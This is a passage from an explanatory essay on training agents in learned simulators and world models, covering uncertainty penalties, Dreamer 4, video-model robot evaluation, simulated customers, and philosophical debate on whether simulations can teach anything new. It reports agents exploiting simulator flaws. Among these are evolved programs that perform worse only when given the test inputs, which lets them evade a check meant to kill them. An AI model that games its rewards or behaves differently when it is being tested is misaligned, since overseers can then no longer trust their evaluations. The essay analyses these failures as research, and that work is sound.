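A penalty for uncertainty lowers the reward wherever the model is unsure:

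adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × estimated uncertainty

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Tianhe Yu and colleagues (2020) found that this method outperformed earlier ones in standard tests of learning from fixed recordings, and in two tasks that needed behaviour different from what was recorded. But the penalty applies to unfamiliar strategies whether or not they would work, so it can discard true discoveries as well as false ones.

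In all these experiments, the "real" environment was a physics engine, so the defences helped policies transfer from a learned simulator to a hand-written one. An ensemble's members share their data and design, so they can all make the same error, as several physics engines can.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains why no such defence can be complete. It calls a world model exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, as happens when a small change to a policy raises its value in the model but lowers it in reality. The paper proves that when policies can change their behaviour over time, some pair is always reversed, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. Similar results hold for other large sets of policies. But the reversed pair might be two poor policies that no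 search would choose, or the difference between them might be tiny.

The paper therefore also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before serious reversals become possible. It doubles the bound that Lobel and Parr proved for the simulation lemma because the comparison involves two policies. If the designers will accept a difference of 5% of the maximum value, a model that misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step allows a planning horizon of about 27 steps. An error of 1% allows fewer than four, which supports keeping rollouts short.

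### What has replaced these defences?

Newer world models generate video and can have more than a billion parameters, so training several copies takes a lot of compute. *HaWMPO* (2026) keeps the idea of a penalty but uses a separate network to detect video segments that contain hallucinations and reduces their influence on training.

A learned model's uncertainty can understate its error. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) generated eight predictions for each of 64 recorded runs of a humanoid robot. The ratio of the variation among the predictions to their true error would be about 1 if the two matched. It was 0.67 for their large video model and 0.28 for a smaller world model, so both were overconfident.

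Amigo and colleagues use exploits to find out where a world model needs more data. Their Unitree G1 humanoid had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In the first world model, the policy learned to move its hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into its grasp. In another exploit, the hand pulled the box closer from a distance. The team ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and trained the model further on the recordings. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5.

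The final policy, trained only in the corrected model, lifted the box in 8 of 10 real trials. A policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7, and one trained in the same model with PPO, an older algorithm, succeeded once. None of the reported trials tested a policy that had appeared to succeed in the uncorrected model, so we can't tell how much the extra data helped. Still, when a policy works only in the model, trying it on the real robot produces useful data for correcting the model, as long as the robot can attempt it safely.

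### Diamonds from recorded play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including their mouse and keyboard actions. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

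Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and recognise completed tasks, and finally practised inside its own predictions. As precautions, Hafner and colleagues started each imagined run from a recorded situation and reduced the agent's reward if its actions moved too far from those of the imitating policy. Half the clips used to train the policy showed someone completing a task, and the team also left these out when training the predictions, to keep the model from becoming too optimistic.

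The team then tested the agent in the actual game, in 1,000 episodes of one hour each, starting in a random world with no equipment. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes and an iron one in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. A policy built on Gemma 3, a general model trained on images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% after learning only by imitation. Dreamer 4's agent also did better after practising in the world model than after imitation alone, and the improvement was greatest for the hardest items.

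This is strong evidence that practice inside a learned simulator can produce skills that work outside it. It is weaker evidence that such practice can discover new strategies, because the agent had to stay close to human behaviour and followed a fixed sequence of subtasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version that had no human examples and found diamonds within 100 million steps of play in the actual game. That version could explore more freely because it kept correcting its predictions as it played.

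Hafner and colleagues also asked a person to attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside several world models. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the larger version of Oasis, a rival model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often generated a large structure that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

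### Video models as robot simulators

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind adapted its video generator, Veo, to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would see. The team ran eight policies on five tasks in Veo and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. Veo ranked the policies accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded. In some generated videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

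Other models have the opposite bias. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were on the real robot, although the comparison used only five real trials per policy and task. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which compared models with a physics engine instead of a real robot, older video models showed robots completing tasks after failed grasps. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but are useful for ranking policies.

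Yin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.877 between predicted and real success for 18 policies, with 20 real trials each. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies and 540 trials. That test was easier because the video model received the actions the policy had taken in the real trial. If the robot had missed an object and reached for it again, the model's inputs would include the second attempt. In the Veo and *PlayWorld* tests, the policy had to respond to the generated images, so a wrong image could change what it did next.

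Reducing computation can also reverse a ranking of policies, much as a longer time step can change the result in a physics engine. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested five video models that generate each prediction by removing noise in several steps. With only two steps, some of the models ranked the policy Octo above the policy OpenVLA, the reverse of the two policies' real order.

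Such agreement also depends on which policies are tested. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an error in the model. The policies in the Veo comparison were trained on human demonstrations on real robots, not in the video model.

Yin and colleagues trained policies inside their models. They started with a policy that had learned from fewer than ten demonstrations, and used reinforcement learning to adjust only the random noise from which the policy generated its actions. Practising in the model trained on robot play raised real success rates by up to 65%. The policy also went beyond its demonstrations by learning ways to recover from mistakes, such as scooping up an object. In the model trained on human demonstrations, training became unstable as the policy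 exploited the model's wrong predictions, and real success rates fell.

Video models can also reveal dangerous behaviour before a real robot carries it out. The Veo team used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same.

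### Learned worlds or calibrated engines?

Some researchers expect learned models to replace hand-written engines for most robot tasks. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Vincent Sitzmann describes video models as a potential universal simulator for robots, though he sees several obstacles. The Veo team argues that a physics engine needs a digital model of every object, simulates soft objects and people poorly, and can take months of expert work before its images look real. A video model can simulate a new object from a single edited picture. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, add that results from hand-written simulators often correlate poorly with real ones. Their own video model preserved the ranking of policies, but interactions between objects were hard to make realistic.

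Others prefer physics engines calibrated to real scenes. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Vedder is highly confident that this approach will win. He expects robots, like language models, to learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with the second stage taking place in traditional simulators.

World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) offers some evidence for this view. The company reconstructs a real task as a simulation, then checks the simulation by repeating the same movements in both and comparing the outcomes. It reports that policies trained without any real data packed boxes and routed cables on real robots, and that some worked for an hour without help. On a task of passing a cube between two arms, it ran each version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation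 and 100 times on the robot, and found that the versions ranked in the same order in both. The company was testing its own product on tasks it chose, but the policies trained in the simulator could have learned to exploit its flaws, which would have made them likely to fail on real robots.

Neither side has shown that its approach is better, because their experiments use different robots and tasks. A fair comparison would mean training policies for the same task in both kinds of simulator, with the same amount of real data, and running them all on the same robot.

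Learned and conventional simulators are also starting to merge. World Labs uses generative models to create realistic scenes, and a driving system called OmniDreams generates camera images with a learned model while a conventional simulator handles the traffic and physics. This kind of combination could stop a box from teleporting, as long as the conventional simulator sets the box's position.

### Simulated customers and tools

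Developers now use language models to simulate people when training and testing other AI agents. In τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order, while the agent works with a real database. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people who played the customer in 165 of these tasks with 31 simulated customers, using the same agent throughout.

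With people, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. With most general-purpose language models it did better, by as much as 14 percentage points. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and complained less. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, shows some of the differences:

| Share of the customer's messages that were | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
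| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The agent did worse with four models designed to imitate people than with real customers, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions for the role. When they told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found, some of its behaviour became more lifelike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

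The benchmark's automatic score was another source of error. When it marked a conversation as a failure, the person who played the customer considered the conversation successful 70.6% of the time. Training on that score could therefore teach an agent the wrong behavior even if the customers were real.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the language model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

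These studies tested an existing agent. An agent trained with simulated customers could learn to depend on their habits, for example by never asking for an order number because the customer always supplies it. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations and on 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. When tested with nine other simulated users, agents trained with this simulated user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5. All nine may share errors, as can happen with tests in a second physics engine. The evidence for a system called UserRL is stronger because, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), tests with real people confirmed its gains.

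Language models can also stand in for software tools. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) gives a model the agent's previous actions, a description of the tools and an example of a completed task, and the model writes a response the software might have returned. No program tracks what has changed. If an agent cancels an order twice, a real database would reject the second request, but a language model might approve it and issue another refund. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that agents trained with such mistakes are optimising for corrupted rewards. Its benchmark measures how well a model reproduces the behaviour of software when given the rules, so simulating software with hidden rules would need a separate test.

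## Can a simulation reveal anything its builders did not put in?

Engineers write some simulators by hand and train others on recordings, but either way the computer works only with what they supply. This suggests an argument against learning anything new from a simulation:

1. A simulation works out the consequences of its assumptions, meaning its rules, its parameter values and its starting state.
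2. Its results therefore contain no information about the world beyond what those assumptions contain.
3. The builders supplied the assumptions, so they already had this information.
4. A simulation therefore can't teach its builders anything new about the world.

Philosophers who doubt simulations rarely defend the whole argument. They usually accept the first two steps and disagree about what follows. The third step is the weakest, because people can make assumptions without knowing everything they imply.

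### Surprise and confounding

Morgan (2005) makes a milder version of the argument in *Experiments versus models*, which compares economists' mathematical models with their laboratory experiments. She grants that a model can surprise its builder, but argues that only an experiment can "confound", meaning produce a surprising result that existing theory can't explain. Economists set the limits on what their models can do, so they can trace even a startling result back to the assumptions, whereas the people in an experiment can do things that no theory predicts.

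Morgan's example is a classroom market that Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. Students received cards with price limits for buying or selling, then bargained with each other. The average price was lower than standard theory predicted and the number of sales was higher, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards the predicted equilibrium. He could not have found this result if his rules had forced the students to trade as the theory says. Morgan warns that experimenters who control too much lose the chance to be confounded.

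Later philosophers applied her distinction to computer simulations. French and Murphy (2021), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, describe Claus Beisbart's example of the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887. Physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the ether. Michelson and Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through it but did not find the expected effect. A simulation would have needed an assumption about the Earth's speed through the ether, so it could only have returned the consequences of that assumption.

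Agents trained in simulators face the same limit. An agent can try movements nobody has thought of, but the simulated floor always responds as programmed. The freedom Morgan asks for has to belong to the part of the world under study, which here is the floor.

### Do experiments have a monopoly on surprise?

In *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, Parke (2014) rejects the idea that experiments are generally better than simulations. The views she criticizes include Morgan's claim that experiments support stronger conclusions because they are made of the same material as the world.

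Parke's main example is Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* bacteria, which have been evolving in 12 flasks since 1988. In three of the populations, the mutation rate rose about a hundredfold. Researchers inferred that the same might happen in related bacteria that cause disease, an inference that depends on the bacteria being similar organisms. The researchers also noticed that average cell size increased in jumps. In one population it stayed level for 300 generations, then grew by more than 25% in the next 100. They suggested that the cause, rare beneficial mutations that spread quickly, might also explain sudden changes in the fossil record. This second inference depends on how populations evolve, and hardly at all on what the fossil species were made of.

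Sometimes an experiment would add nothing to what scientists can already calculate. For example, chemists understand chemical bonds well enough to calculate how replacing one atom with another will change an angle in the backbone of DNA, and Parke argues that they would learn no more by making the replacement in a laboratory.

She separates unexpected behaviour from hidden mechanisms in her discussion of surprise. Unexpected behaviour is common in simulations. Charles Ofria and colleagues, for example, wanted a population of self-copying computer programs that could not adapt. They ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed the original if the mutation was beneficial. The population adapted anyway, because the programs evolved to perform worse when they received the inputs used in the test.

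A hidden mechanism is one that was present from the start without anyone knowing. Barbara McClintock found one when she studied the colour patterns of maize and discovered that genes can move along a chromosome. Parke argues that simulations can contain hidden mechanisms too, because simple rules can have an unsuspected power to generate complex patterns. One example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its agents live on a chessboard and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours turned mixed boards into fully segregated ones. This shows that mild preferences can be enough to cause segregation, but not that they caused it in any real city.

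Parke concedes that physical systems are arguably much better for uncovering mechanisms at the level of molecules or individuals. For robots, this leaves most of what matters in Morgan's claim intact. Simulated gaits often fail because of low-level details, such as how a foot grips or a limb bends, and researchers cannot uncover these mechanisms in a simulator that omits them.

### How a dinosaur might have walked

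Adrian Currie argued in 2018 that productive surprise, which makes researchers reconsider what they thought they knew, has two sources in science. One is contact with new observations, which experiments provide. The other is combining different parts of existing knowledge, which simulations do well.

One of Currie's examples is a search for a gait, much like those engineers run for robots. In 2013, William Sellers and colleagues simulated *Argentinosaurus*, a dinosaur about 40 metres long that may have weighed 83 tonnes, and used machine learning to find a way for it to walk. Larger animals are weaker for their weight. If an animal doubles in length and keeps its shape, its weight increases eightfold, but the cross-section of its muscles, which determines their force, increases only fourfold, so each kilogram of body has half as much force to move it.

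The simulated dinosaur could walk with a realistic amount of muscle only if its joints moved through a restricted range. A joint that bends less can use shorter muscle fibres, so the same mass of muscle can hold more fibres side by side and produce more force. Biologists already knew how muscle force scales and what the skeleton looked like, but they needed the simulation to connect these facts to a limit on the animal's joints.

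The muscle properties in the simulation came from living animals, so the result could be wrong if dinosaur muscle was different. Searching for a better gait would not reveal that mistake.

### Inferences rather than experiments

Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, divide the ways of learning about the world into discovery and inference. They use "discovery" to mean learning that requires contact with the world through observation or experiment. Inference transforms existing knowledge while preserving its truth or probability. They classify simulations only as inference.

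Although this sounds like the sceptical argument, Beisbart and Norton reject its conclusion because an inference can produce new knowledge when nobody knew the result before. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, likewise treats a simulation as an argument that the computer carries out. A person need not be able to follow every step for it to count as one. Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres was still an argument, even though it used a computer to solve about 100,000 smaller problems and 12 referees could not confirm all of it in four years.

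Training algorithms also use random numbers, but these don't bring in information from outside the program. Beisbart and Norton explain why with a simple sum. To estimate the total of all the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, a computer can draw 10,000 of them at random, add them up and multiply by 100. The answer will probably be within 1.15% of the true total. The result is about the same whether the random numbers come from a roulette wheel, a Geiger counter or a piece of software, so it reveals nothing about the wheel or the counter.

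Two training runs with different random numbers may find different gaits for a simulated robot. But the random numbers affect only which gait a run finds. The simulator's program determines how far each gait would carry the robot, including gaits that no run ever tries.

*Why computer simulations are not inferences* disagrees with Beisbart and Norton. It accepts that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but holds that people use and learn from them differently from arguments. It proposes calling them "surrogate experiments", which researchers knowingly perform on the wrong kind of system. This may better describe how researchers work, since they do try things in a simulation to see what happens. But the description does little to settle whether a simulated gait will work on a robot, because a surrogate experiment also needs a reason to think that the substitute behaves like the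 real thing.

### Can an inference be surprising?

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that surprise at the end of a proof only shows that the reader has not understood it yet. On this view, a simulation surprises people only because their reasoning is limited, and it would never surprise a logically perfect reasoner.

French and Murphy use Albert Einstein's derivation of *E* = *mc*² to question the idea that a derived result surprises us because we lose track of a long argument. Karl Popper thought that the result must have surprised Einstein, yet the paper is only three pages long, too short for him to have lost track of the argument. Other physicists had already linked mass and energy in the study of electromagnetism, and one had derived *E* = (4/3)*mc*². French and Murphy suggest that the surprise lay in deriving such a relationship from general principles about space and time.

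An inference can also force people to give up a belief about the world. Galileo imagined tying a light ball to a heavy one and dropping them together. If heavier things fall faster, the pair should fall faster than the heavy ball alone, because it weighs more. But the light ball should also hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly. Galileo needed no new measurement to show that these two predictions contradict each other.

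The contradiction alone doesn't show which assumption is wrong. As French and Murphy note, a follower of Aristotle could reply that the tied balls count as one object, so the light ball does not slow the heavy one. Similarly, if a simulated robot falls where the real one walks, engineers know that the simulator or its settings are wrong, but they may need more measurements to find the error.

### Evidence at second hand

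Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, asks when knowledge gained from a simulation is new. By her strict standard, knowledge is "genuinely new" to a person only if it did not already follow from what they knew. Someone who knows they are 1.8 metres tall, weigh 75.5 kilograms, and can recall the formula for body mass index learns nothing genuinely new by calculating that theirs is 23.3. The number may still be "psychologically new" if they had never worked it out.

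Parker argues that simulations can meet even this standard, because their results are often higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. For example, a patient whose pathologist says a tumour is benign may never see the tissue sample or know how to read it. If the pathologist is reliable, the statement is still good evidence, because it stands in for the medical evidence.

She illustrates this with two invented scientists. Sam, a meteorologist, uses a forecasting system that other people built, and it predicts 41°C in two days. He hasn't seen the recent observations that went into the forecast, but he knows the system is usually right to within a few degrees, so the forecast can give him genuinely new knowledge. Sarah, an astrophysicist, writes her own equations to test whether an undiscovered planet could explain the orbits of some icy objects beyond Neptune. If she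 already knows her equations are accurate enough, the answer follows from what she knows, so it is only psychologically new to her.

Sam's position is common in robotics, where engineers use physics engines that other people wrote and robot models that manufacturers supplied. Parker points out that in such cases no single person may know enough to have reached the result. She concedes that someone with all the scientific community's knowledge and perfect reasoning would learn nothing new from a simulation.

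Parker's account depends on the simulation being reliable for the question at hand, and she thinks scientists are often unsure whether it is. Searching for strategies makes this problem worse because it favours strategies that look good in the simulator, which may be ones it models badly. The simulator that Hasselmann and colleagues used for their swarms was accurate for a random walk but not for evolved networks. Accuracy on ordinary behaviour therefore doesn't justify trusting a simulator's results for a strategy found by search.

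### What a learned strategy can contain

Simulation can reveal strategies that nobody knew, even though they follow from the program, just as new theorems follow from axioms that mathematicians may have known for centuries. The mechanics behind the Fosbury flop, a high-jump technique, had been known since Isaac Newton, long before athletes adopted it. Athletes would learn something new from a simulation that found such a technique first, provided that its model of the body and the jump was accurate enough.

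A simulation cannot reveal facts about the world that its assumptions leave out. Suppose an agent learns a gait that drags one foot quickly, in a simulator whose friction rule ignores speed. The training algorithm uses only the simulator, so with the same random numbers it would produce exactly the same gait whether or not real floors follow that rule. The engineers therefore cannot tell from the gait whether the rule is accurate, and a longer search would not help.

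The distinction between what builders put into a simulator and what they leave out is less clear than the sceptical argument suggests, because builders put in some things by accident. Nobody at Nvidia intended its physics engine, PhysX, to throw cans out of baskets, but the cause was already in the program.

Recordings can also bring in facts about the world that nobody has noticed. For example, the flight recordings used to correct Swift's simulator captured differences between real flight and the model, and nobody needed to know what caused them. A search in such a simulator could find a strategy that uses a real effect no engineer has identified. This fits the second step of the sceptical argument, because the information still came from the world through the recordings. But it contradicts the third step, because the builders supplied the information without knowing what it was.

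### Circuits that used unmodelled physics

A search that scores its candidates on physical hardware can use effects that no programmer has described. Adrian Thompson showed this at the University of Sussex in 1996. He evolved a circuit on 100 logic cells of a chip that can be rewired by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to produce a high voltage for one of two tones, 1 kilohertz and 10 kilohertz, and a low voltage for the other. Engineers would normally give such a circuit a clock to time the signal, but Thompson's had none, and its cells respond within billionths of a second, a tiny fraction of either tone's period.

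Thompson loaded every candidate onto the real chip, played it both tones and measured the output. After several thousand generations, the best circuit worked almost perfectly. About two-thirds of its cells could be held at a fixed value without harm, but some of the cells that did matter had no wired path to the output. They must have influenced the circuit in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A standard simulator of digital logic would have given those cells no effect at all, so evolution inside it could not have found this circuit.

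Whether the circuit counts as confounding in Morgan's sense depends on the theory used to explain it. Digital logic can't explain how an unconnected cell affects the output, but electromagnetism probably can. French and Murphy point out that much depends on what counts as the "given realm of theory".

The accidental radio receiver that Bird and Layzell evolved in 2002 is a second example. A simulation of the board's components would normally leave out the nearby computers whose signals the circuit picked up. Bird and Layzell argued that evolution could produce a new kind of sensor because it took place in hardware. In a simulation, the programmer decides in advance how the environment can affect an agent.

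Both circuits also show that a result from the physical world may hold only in the setup that produced it. Thompson's performed about 7% worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, and it did not transfer reliably to other chips of the same type. It was dependable only within the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. The radio worked only when nearby computers were switched on. In each case, evolution had found something true about one piece of hardware in one room, and, as with a result from a simulator, further evidence was needed to show that the circuit would work elsewhere.

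Thompson's remedy resembled domain randomisation. In later work, he evolved circuits on several chips at once, kept at different temperatures, so that a circuit could not score well by relying on one chip's peculiarities. This can produce a more dependable circuit, but it also rules out designs that use an effect found on only one chip.

### Is exploiting a bug creative?

Some exploits are original and effective within their simulators, so they count as creative there under the definition Lehman and colleagues adopt. Examples include the colliding corners of Sims's jumping creatures and the way Ofria's programs survived their test. People who find similar tricks in video games often get credit for ingenuity.

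Other high scores take hardly any invention. In Ha and Schmidhuber's learned version of Doom, for example, an agent could survive because the monsters never fired. A high score from a bug is therefore not enough to show creativity, even on a generous definition.

Whether an exploit has value depends on what the researchers want. The overflow exploit in Feldt's braking simulation was useless for stopping an aircraft safely, but it exposed a fault in the simulator.

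Another objection is that the agent did not find the strategy in a creative way. The philosopher Berys Gaut argues that creativity requires "flair", which rules out results reached by pure accident or by mechanically following a procedure. Evolution and reinforcement learning respond only to scores, so they can find a strategy without any understanding of why it works or how a bug differs from a law of physics. On this view, an agent that doesn't know it is breaking a rule is not being clever when it breaks it.

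This objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to strategies that work in reality. Swift learned its tighter turns through the same kind of training that taught Habitat's agents to slide along walls. If learning that way means the wall-sliders were not creative, then Swift was not creative either. Calling only Swift creative requires a different reason, and the obvious one is that the wall-sliders' shortcut failed on a real robot. But it failed because the simulator was inaccurate, and the agents had no way to learn that during training.
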